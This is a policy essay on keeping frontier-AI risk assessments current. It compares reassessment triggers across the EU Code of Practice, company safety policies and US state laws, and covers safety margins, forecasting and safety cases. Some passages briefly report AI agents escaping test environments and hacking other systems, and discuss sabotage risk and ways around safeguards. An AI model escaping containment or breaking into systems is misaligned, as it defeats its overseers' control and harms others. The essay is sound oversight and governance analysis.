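Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it too.

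These conditions make the argument more visible and harder to use casually, but they don't limit how often Anthropic can use it, so the Board and the Trust could approve ten small steps in a row. Anthropic also decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. The duty to report absolute risk protects better against drift, because a model's absolute risk does not fall when a competitor releases a riskier one.

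Another protection is to freeze the point of comparison. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as one possible meaning of "otherwise". This example applies to a single threshold, but it prevents help from later models from gradually becoming part of the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology similarly compares a model with the tools of 2021.

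A frozen baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. Researchers can block chatbots for a control group, as Active Site did, but people who learned to work without AI will become harder to find. Almost every new model may eventually cross the threshold, which would then no longer help a company choose between them. Anthropic's example freezes only the AI models, so an assessor can still take account of better DNA screening or faster software repairs. Freezing the defences as well would make the assessment out of date because it would ignore these improvements.

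Comparison with a frozen baseline shows how far the danger has risen since a given year, while a marginal comparison shows how much a particular release would change it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs both, but only the frozen baseline can show that many acceptable decisions have added up to an unacceptable risk.

### Time to adapt

Rival models become more capable partly because the same performance gets cheaper. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency as an example. At that rate, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $11 million three years later, even if chip prices did not fall. Far more organisations could then afford it. Running a model gets cheaper too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell around five- to tenfold a year.

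Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, and nobody can recall the copies. When such a model catches up with a leading closed model, people can get the same help from it even if the restrictions on access to the closed model still work perfectly. An assessment that relied on those restrictions then becomes a much less useful guide to the danger people face.

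Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should use what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. Governments and companies can strengthen their defences during this time. Permanently preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as more people became able to build such models.

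In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues offer a way to think about how to use that time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. Some measures help to avoid harmful use, such as screening DNA orders; some defend against it, such as repairing software; and others remedy the damage. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards DNA screening as only one tool among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

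One objection is that society may waste the time before a dangerous capability spreads, and the American screening rules support it. Even if nothing else goes wrong, three and a half years will have passed between the 2024 framework and the full introduction of its replacement. If a dangerous capability took two years to spread, a defence that slow would arrive too late. Yet screening had unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June 2026 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for a law to make screening compulsory. In November NTI was still urging Congress to pass one.

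Project Glasswing used the buffer more deliberately, by giving defenders a powerful model early, but finding flaws proved much easier than getting them fixed. The makers of DNA-screening software adapted more quickly when they repaired a gap that researchers had found in 2025. A few companies knew about the problem and could solve it with an update. Defences that need a new law, or work from thousands of unpaid maintainers, will probably take much longer, so a buffer that is long enough for one threat could be too short for another.

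People outside the company also need to know that the buffer has begun. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to harm and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. If a company doesn't disclose a new capability, others may learn of it only when a rival releases a model with the same capability, and by then much of the buffer will have passed.

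## When the rules require a new assessment

Company policies, European law and new American state laws all contain *reassessment triggers*, which are events or dates that require a developer to assess a model again. Most concern changes the developer makes itself. They work much less well when the model stays the same but another company changes something.

### Types of trigger

The simplest trigger for a new assessment is a date, because nobody has to notice a change first. If the price of running a model falls tenfold in a year, it falls by about 17 percent a month, and no single month's drop may ever seem worth a review. Over six months the price falls by 68 percent, which the developer should notice at a half-yearly review. But if something changes the day after a review, the developer may not examine it until the next one.

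A change to the model, such as further training, is also easy to act on, because the developer makes the change and can measure its effect. Changes in tools or use are harder to track when they happen outside the company.

An incident is stronger evidence than a test result because something has actually gone wrong. But rules meant to prevent catastrophes can't wait for one to happen, so a useful incident trigger has to include near misses. New research can give an earlier warning. For example, SecureBio and RAND found that wrong advice had held back many novices in the Active Site trial, which gave assessors a reason to trust the trial's reassuring result for less time. Someone still has to decide whether such a finding matters for a particular model.

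### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The part of the code on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has the most detailed reassessment triggers of any current rules.

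Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Each company has to choose and justify its own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, inference compute or affordances. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment.

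Before releasing a model, a signatory also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful requirement in the Code. If it had applied to o1-preview in 2024, it might have made OpenAI state its assumption that novices had no other way to get laboratory work done.

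Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
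- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways, or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because the old tests no longer reflect real use or much better tests now exist.

The example about incidents also applies to companies other than the one involved. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other signatories with similar models had a reason to check their own reports.

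If a company deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Incident reports, by contrast, have fixed deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company could therefore meet every reporting deadline and still take months to reconsider whether the model is safe.

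Signatories also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. A signatory can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

The exception for unchanged models is risky if a company decides that nothing has changed because it has not altered its product, even though the model can now do more with other companies' services. The Code only weakly supports this narrow reading, because its examples of affordances include access to tools and physical systems without specifying who provides it.

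A separate yearly review covers the company's whole risk-management process, including how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months. This gives staff another chance to notice changes outside the company. The regulator may be less able to notice them. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

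### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for advanced models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let someone other than the developer start a reassessment. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a suspected risk, and the Office can then test the model. The conditions that companies list in their Model Reports should help officials, who can ask why a company did nothing after one was met. But these powers are only a backstop, because the Commission has no duty to test a model whenever outside conditions change.

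The first cases seem likely to concern incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the rules could exclude some of the clearest warnings about a model because they came before its release.

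### How Anthropic's triggers changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to testing its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

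The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to act on new evidence. If it became clear that testers had underrated a model already in use, and that it could pass a test for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Version 2, from October 2024, added a preliminary check. Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had assessed this way. That meant either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The company used calendar time for the improvements because it had no good way to measure their combined effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order it.

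Version 3 replaced this system in February 2026. Under the current text, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model available to the public and some that it uses only internally. Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has publicly analysed.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from acting against people's intentions or from automating research. The analysis is then due within 30 days.

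The new reports cover more than the old tests. They have to explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, which gives them an obvious place to discuss changes in outside conditions. They also cover older models that are still in use, some of which might never again have met the "notably more capable" standard. But both events that require an earlier analysis concern the models themselves, and Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or risky. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

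### Other companies and American states

Google DeepMind has made a similar change. The 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version instead requires a further risk assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

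California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies heavily on what companies promise. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain what would cause them to update it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Fixed dates | Changes to the model | Changes in tools or use |
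|---|---|---|---|
| European Code of Practice | Most capable models every six months, with exceptions; company framework every year | New assessment before release of a materially changed version | Update if the change materially undermines the safety justification |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | Extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models | No separate trigger |
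| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | None for models already in use | New frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Changes OpenAI makes, if the existing report no longer reasonably applies |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | No set interval | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No separate trigger |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year; summaries of risks from internal use normally every three months | Report with each new or substantially modified model | Only if the developer's own framework includes one |
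| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework every year | Report with each new or substantially modified model | Only if the developer's own framework includes one |

Both state laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law automatically requires a new assessment of the model after an incident.

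According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. So OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to an outside event, but the framework has no equivalent provision requiring it to reassess a model when an outside service makes that model more dangerous.

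Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so a voluntary trigger for a new assessment becomes enforceable once the framework includes it. Companies can avoid this by putting their more ambitious promises in other documents. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If the timetable for Risk Reports appears only in the main policy, California may be unable to penalise Anthropic for missing it.

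In May, OpenAI (2026) also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Code. The company says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

### A laboratory that takes orders from agents

Suppose that in January 2027 a cloud laboratory opens an interface through which any AI agent can order and pay for experiments. The laboratory asks few questions, and no developer changes a model. In the earlier invented example, making plans easier to carry out raised the risk added by the same planning skill from 0.003 to 0.06. The table shows what each rule would require.

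| Rule | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Code | Each signatory whose safety justification depended on laboratory work being hard to obtain | Reassess the affected risks and update the Model Report | Within a reasonable time of learning about the interface |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Deal with it in the next regular Risk Report, if it is material | Up to about seven months later |
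| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Nothing, unless it adds the laboratory to its own products or makes another change that triggers a review | Before that launch |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Nothing until a model improves enough to require an assessment | No fixed date |
| California and New York | Large developers | Nothing specific to the interface, unless their own frameworks require it | At the next annual review or relevant release |

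Only the European Code would clearly require a new assessment because of the interface, and even then it would depend on the company's original argument. If the company had listed easy access to automated laboratories as a condition that would invalidate its justification, it would find it hard to dispute the duty to reassess. If it had not, the AI Office could still argue that the model's affordances had changed or that the assessment had become materially inaccurate.

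A company that already treats its models as dangerous in biology and relies on safeguards would still need to check whether those safeguards are sufficient. It could fairly say that its original verdict never depended on novices' lack of skill. But if a user who gets past the safeguards can now do much more harm, safeguards that were good enough before may no longer be.

Signatories would also have to run the new tests with tools like those people are expected to use with the model. These include tools already used with similar models, if the signatory knows about them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. For example, a signatory that knew a rival's agents were ordering experiments could not simply rerun its old multiple-choice questions.

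The seven-month delay at Anthropic arises because the cut-off date for its reports can be up to 30 days before publication. If the interface opened the day after the cut-off, the company could leave it out of that report and publish the next one six months later. Anthropic would be free to act sooner. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's usage policy in force since November 2026 requires a qualified person to watch an agent's autonomous physical actions and stop them if necessary. This rule would reduce accidents among customers who follow it, but an attacker would ignore it, and it does not require Anthropic to reassess anything.

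The laboratory is the only company certain to know about the new interface in advance, but none of the rules in the table apply to it or require it to tell AI developers, so each developer would have to find out for itself. The European Code requires signatories to keep gathering information about their models' affordances after release. It suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums, but does not specifically suggest monitoring laboratory services.

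Proposed legislation may leave the same gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published by Anthropic's chief executive in November 2026, sets out principles for a law. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess risks before training new frontier models or starting to use them internally. These requirements would not apply to a model already in use when the laboratory opened. The proposal also includes independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They could raise the problem between releases if their job included watching for outside changes.

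### Judging a model by its likeness to another

Developers release many similar models, and testing each one from scratch would be wasteful. Under the European Code, a company may therefore treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
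- There are no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, to expect materially greater risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent outside testing for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the company identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

The logic is sound when the reference model is still safe, because a weaker but otherwise similar model should then add an acceptable amount of risk too. But the reference model may have been judged safe years ago. If laboratory work has become easier since then, as in the invented example, a comparison would correctly show that an identical new model was no more dangerous than the old one, even though both would now add 20 times as much risk as the old one did when its developer approved it.

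The Code makes this mistake easier because any model that was on the European market before July 2025 can be considered as a reference, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o1-preview meets the date requirement, although the company approved it partly on the grounds that models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

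The Code includes some protections. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full process, which should prevent long chains of models that each rely on similarity to the one before. A model also loses its reference status if new evidence gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or meet all the requirements it had skipped. In the laboratory example, the company would have six more months after someone realised the old verdict no longer held.

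The second version of Anthropic's policy took a similar shortcut by exempting models that were not notably more capable than the last one assessed. The current version allows the company to analyse similar models together if it explains why. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the long section on misaligned models (those that might act against people's intentions) is mostly about Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, with about a page on Anthropic's other models. This makes sense if weaker models are less able to cause that kind of harm, but it would make less sense for misuse of biology if an older model were good enough to plan experiments and had just gained access to a laboratory.

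The shortcut would be safer if it required the company to check the reference model's original assumptions first. The company could still reuse old scores for what the model knows and can do, if the tests were still good, and reconsider only the claims about tools, users and defences.

### Management of change in chemical plants

The chemical industry learned from a fatal accident that a small alteration can invalidate a careful safety assessment. In 1974, engineers at a plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and joined the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe whose design nobody had properly checked. About two months later an explosion killed 28 people, and an official inquiry blamed the failure of the pipe.

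Safety engineers now use *management of change* procedures to prevent such accidents. American workplace safety rules require companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to review changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures before making them. The review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must approve it. Workers whose jobs the change affects need training before the equipment restarts.

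A company can skip the review for a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the same design specification as the old one. This resembles judging an AI model by its similarity to another, but a valve's specification lists the pressures, temperatures and chemicals it must withstand. If the plant raises the pressure, that counts as a separate change, and an identical valve may no longer be adequate. Comparisons between AI models usually rely on test scores, which provide much less information about the conditions in which a model will be safe.

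Management of change would improve on most AI rules in one respect, because it requires an organisation to review a change before making it. The owner of the hypothetical laboratory would have to ask what agents could do with the new interface before opening it. But the owner would know little about the abilities of unreleased models, and AI developers would know little about the laboratory's plans, so neither side's review would be of much use unless they shared information.

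The American procedure mainly covers changes at the plant itself. European law on major chemical hazards also requires operators of the most hazardous sites to review their safety reports at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new facts or new technical knowledge justify it. The authorities can demand a review on this last ground. A similar power over AI developers would suit the laboratory case, since a regulator that learned of the interface could ask every affected company to respond instead of waiting for each to notice.

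Chemical plants are easier to regulate in this way because engineers know the equipment well and can often calculate when it will fail. Nobody can calculate precisely how much a new laboratory service raises the risk from a language model. AI developers also could not fully review every new app when an agent can connect to thousands of them. They would need a quick way to identify the few changes that affect their main safety arguments.

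### Whether six-monthly reports are worth the work

Companies can object that reports on a fixed schedule are redundant. If a model has not changed and nothing has gone wrong, its developer will mostly repeat what it wrote six months earlier. Its specialists could spend that time testing a new model. The European Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so two complete rounds a year would take at least eight weeks.

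Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. In 2024 the company finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation and get better results. It concluded that the three-month interval encouraged rushed work, and extended it to six months. A careful test that finishes late may well be more useful than one that meets the deadline but underestimates the model's capabilities.

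However, the European rule is less demanding than the objection suggests. Companies do not have to repeat parts of an assessment that still apply, and they can sometimes cover several models in one report. The exceptions also remove many pointless updates, because a company that releases a stronger model every few months will often be about to replace its best model when the update is due.

The six-month rule has exceptions and covers only a company's most capable models, but people may go on using older ones for years. For those older models, the European system depends on somebody noticing that the justification has failed. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better in this respect because they cover all of its publicly available models, though a short passage about a large group of them may contain little information.

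A fixed date for reassessment is most useful for catching changes that nobody reports, such as falling prices or a gradual weakening of checks on customers. When that date arrives, a company could go through the conditions it listed before release, record whether each still holds, and run new tests only where the answer has changed or is unclear. This would take far less work than a complete assessment, and it should be done even if the model has not changed.

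## Methods for keeping an assessment current

A rule can require a developer to review an old assessment, but the developer still needs a way to check whether it holds. Some methods take an afternoon, while others cost millions of dollars. Most work better if the developer sets them up when it first makes the assessment.

### Writing down the conditions

The easiest method is to list every claim about the outside world that must be true for the assessment's conclusion to hold. Assessors can find these claims by asking what would make each step of their argument false.

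A condition is useful only if someone could notice that it has failed. "Laboratory work remains difficult" is too vague to ever clearly fail. A better condition is "No cloud laboratory accepts an order from a private individual without asking what it is for", which an employee could check by contacting a few companies.

A list can also state which later models a verdict covers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions they might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended this verdict to future models within a specified scope. That summer METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report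 June-August 2025* (2025).

Outsiders often cannot verify such answers. A bigger weakness is that people seldom write down what they take for granted. Someone who runs a commercial laboratory would probably spot a doubtful assumption about laboratory services sooner than an AI researcher, so it makes sense to show the list to people from other fields.

### Testing combinations

A developer can also test the model together with tools that might supply the steps it can't complete alone. For each step in the threat model, testers look for the tool that currently makes it easiest. They connect the model to that tool, or to a harmless substitute, and ask the relevant kind of user to attempt a safe version of the task. For experimental planning, they might give a novice and a trained biologist the same model, connected to a robot simulator and biological design software.

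The number of possible set-ups soon becomes too large to test. Ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether the model has web access, produce 1,024. Software engineers deal with this by testing a few set-ups that between them include every combination of settings for any two choices. Six set-ups are enough for ten choices, and about a dozen cover every combination for any three. But these tests could still miss a danger that appears only when four particular settings are combined, and real agents have thousands of possible connections.

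Testing each set-up also takes many runs, and outside testers often lack the access or the money for them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that many testers share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits. EquiStamp, a testing company, had received a request for a harder hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

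### Safety margins and the expiry date

A *safety margin* is the distance a developer keeps between a model's measured ability and the level it considers dangerous. A template from METR for company safety policies sets its warning levels well below the scores of human experts and of existing models such as GPT-4o, which scored 57 percent on the laboratory-procedure test ProtocolQA. A model that reaches the warning level on any listed test needs closer examination. As a result, developers will sometimes pay for extra tests or safeguards for a model that turns out to be harmless.

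If ability grows at a steady rate, the margin also gives the verdict an expiry date. Let *m* be the dangerous level divided by the measured ability, and let *d* be the number of months in which ability doubles. After *t* months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). It reaches the dangerous level when that factor equals *m*:

t = d × log₂(m)

Here log₂(m) is the number of doublings left. Suppose a model can complete ten-hour tasks and its developer considers 40-hour tasks dangerous, so *m* is 4 and two doublings remain. If each doubling takes four months, the verdict holds for eight months after testing ends. A report published six months after testing is then current for only two more months. If ability doubles every two months instead, the verdict expires after four months, two months before the report is published.

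The formula also gives the margin a developer needs. If publication takes six months and the verdict has to hold for another six months after that, the margin must be a factor of 8 if ability doubles every four months, or 64 if it doubles every two. Publishing sooner is usually much easier than achieving a margin of 64.

The calculation works best for a verdict that covers a developer's future models or a product that it keeps updating. For a released model that its developer no longer updates, *d* must represent the gains from better scaffolds, tools and budgets, which are harder to express as a steady rate. The formula also requires a measure that can keep doubling, such as task length, so it does not work with a score of 57 percent, which cannot double.

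### Real rates of progress

Researchers have estimated doubling times for the length of tasks that the best models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On the same page, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results. The research firm Lyptus estimates 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table applies each rate to a fourfold margin.

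| Estimate | Doubling time, in months | Life of the verdict, in months | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking (November 2025) | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Lyptus, hacking | 5.7 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| AISI, hacking (February 2026) | 4.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| METR's results, software | 4.2 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

An assessor who used AISI's first estimate to decide how long a verdict would stay current would have had to shorten that period by about 40 percent three months later. Two models released in April 2026 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

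Progress inside a company may be faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If growth in the length of tasks that models can complete sped up by the same factor, a verdict that would once have lasted eight months would now last about four, or anywhere from less than three to just over six. Across that range, a report that took six months to produce would be out of date on publication or within a week of it.

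The starting measurement is uncertain too, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be very hard for AI. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, finds that models reach the top of tests within months that were expected to last for years. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. Such a result shows only the minimum the model can do, so the real margin may be smaller than the calculated one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with tests of AI research.

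Rushed testing has a similar effect. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model before its release instead of weeks. If ability doubles every four months, finishing five weeks earlier saves time in which it would grow by about 22 percent. But if the rushed test finds only half of what the model can do, the assessor overestimates the margin by a factor of two, which is equal to four months of growth.

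A margin can also run out without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that its models, as of 15 July, might dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

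### Why a new tool breaks the calculation

The formula for how long a verdict lasts holds only while ability grows smoothly, and past rates of progress don't predict sudden jumps. With a margin of 4 and a doubling time of four months, a verdict should last eight months. A new tool that doubles the model's ability overnight shortens that by four months, and one that quadruples it makes the verdict out of date immediately.

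The jump can be large even without a new tool. A larger token budget raised AISI's hacking estimate from two hours to 14 hours, an increase equivalent to about 13 months of progress at AISI's February rate.

Other changes lower the level of ability that is dangerous without changing the model's ability. For example, if a new laboratory service makes plans easier to carry out, a simpler plan may be enough to do harm. Repeating the planning tests would then give the same, now incorrect, margin and expiry date.

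### Forecasting

A forecast gives the assessor a value for *d* and some idea of how wrong it could be. The forecaster fits a curve to past results, states a range, and compares it with new results as they arrive. This takes little work beyond running the tests, but the forecast can fail because the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

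On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete software tasks of 15 to 40 hours half the time, with a central guess of 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

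Forecasts based on tests can also be too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes in real research at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the trends suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. If the danger depends on messy practical work, an expiry date based on those forecasts would come too early.

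AI agents' performance on real work can still change quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing some of the code for running models. Because success varies so much by type of task, an average could be badly wrong for the particular skill in the threat model, so an assessor should forecast that skill specifically.

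Anthropic has built forecasting into its policy. Its threshold for AI-driven progress is twice the fastest earlier rate, and Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company can meet it by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Such a threshold gives a company time to prepare, but it also makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders will find hard to check.

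### Watching users and the outside world

Developers that run their own products can check whether people use a model as the assessment assumed. A program sorts a sample of conversations by subject and picks out those that match the threat model for trained staff to read. The developer has to start early because, as Srivastava and Sah warn, an organisation that does not record the relevant information at the time may lose the evidence for good.

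If dangerous conversations are rare, most of the conversations a program flags will be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the program catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. The developer also cannot see what people do with copies of an open-weight model, or what they do in the laboratory after the conversation ends.

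Other changes are visible only outside the company. For a verdict that depends on laboratory work being hard to obtain, useful indicators include:

- the cheapest contract that a cloud laboratory offers;
- whether it accepts customers who have no institution behind them;
- whether a person reviews each order;
- whether AI agents can place orders directly.

Every month, an employee could ask several providers to quote a price for a harmless experiment. This would take a few days and also show how closely each provider questions its customers. But a provider could change its terms the day after a check, and a new provider might not be on the list.

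If a verdict depends on a company restricting access to its model, the main indicator is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that in June 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. An assessor could therefore expect a new closed model's hacking ability to become widely available after only about half a year, even if access to the model itself stays restricted.

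Each indicator needs a limit, set in advance, at which somebody has to act.

### Safety cases that can lapse

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that when one piece of evidence goes out of date, the developer can see which parts of the argument fail.

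OpenAI's argument about o1-preview could take this form. Test scores would support the claim that the model cannot replace laboratory skill, and a dated survey of laboratory services could support the unstated claim that nothing else available to a novice can replace it. When the survey expires, the conclusion about novices loses its support, even though the test scores are still valid. The developer then knows that it needs to repeat only the survey.

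*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that would partly automate this process, using two ideas from work on self-driving cars. Developers write the safety argument in a form that a program can check for consistency. They also attach measurable indicators to individual claims, each with a limit past which the claim no longer holds. Cârlan and colleagues applied the approach to a template safety case for hacking ability.

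The lapse of a claim does not prove that a model is dangerous. Srivastava and Sah propose that organisations take an action only if their confidence in it exceeds a level they set beforehand, with a higher level for more serious risks. As evidence ages, confidence may fall below that level. The organisation can then gather new evidence, add safeguards or postpone the decision.

A safety case may also need a different kind of argument as models improve. AISI explains that a safety case can rely on tests showing a lack of ability only while models lack that ability. In early 2025, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that such arguments would fail within a year. Once models have the ability, developers have to show that their safeguards work against a capable model. That evidence goes out of date when somebody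 finds a new way around the safeguards, so it needs different indicators.

Building a safety case takes much more work than listing conditions, because someone has to justify every link in the argument. A neat structure can also hide weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and for how Anthropic framed the questions. An expiry date on the survey would not have helped, because it was poor evidence from the start.

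### A worked page

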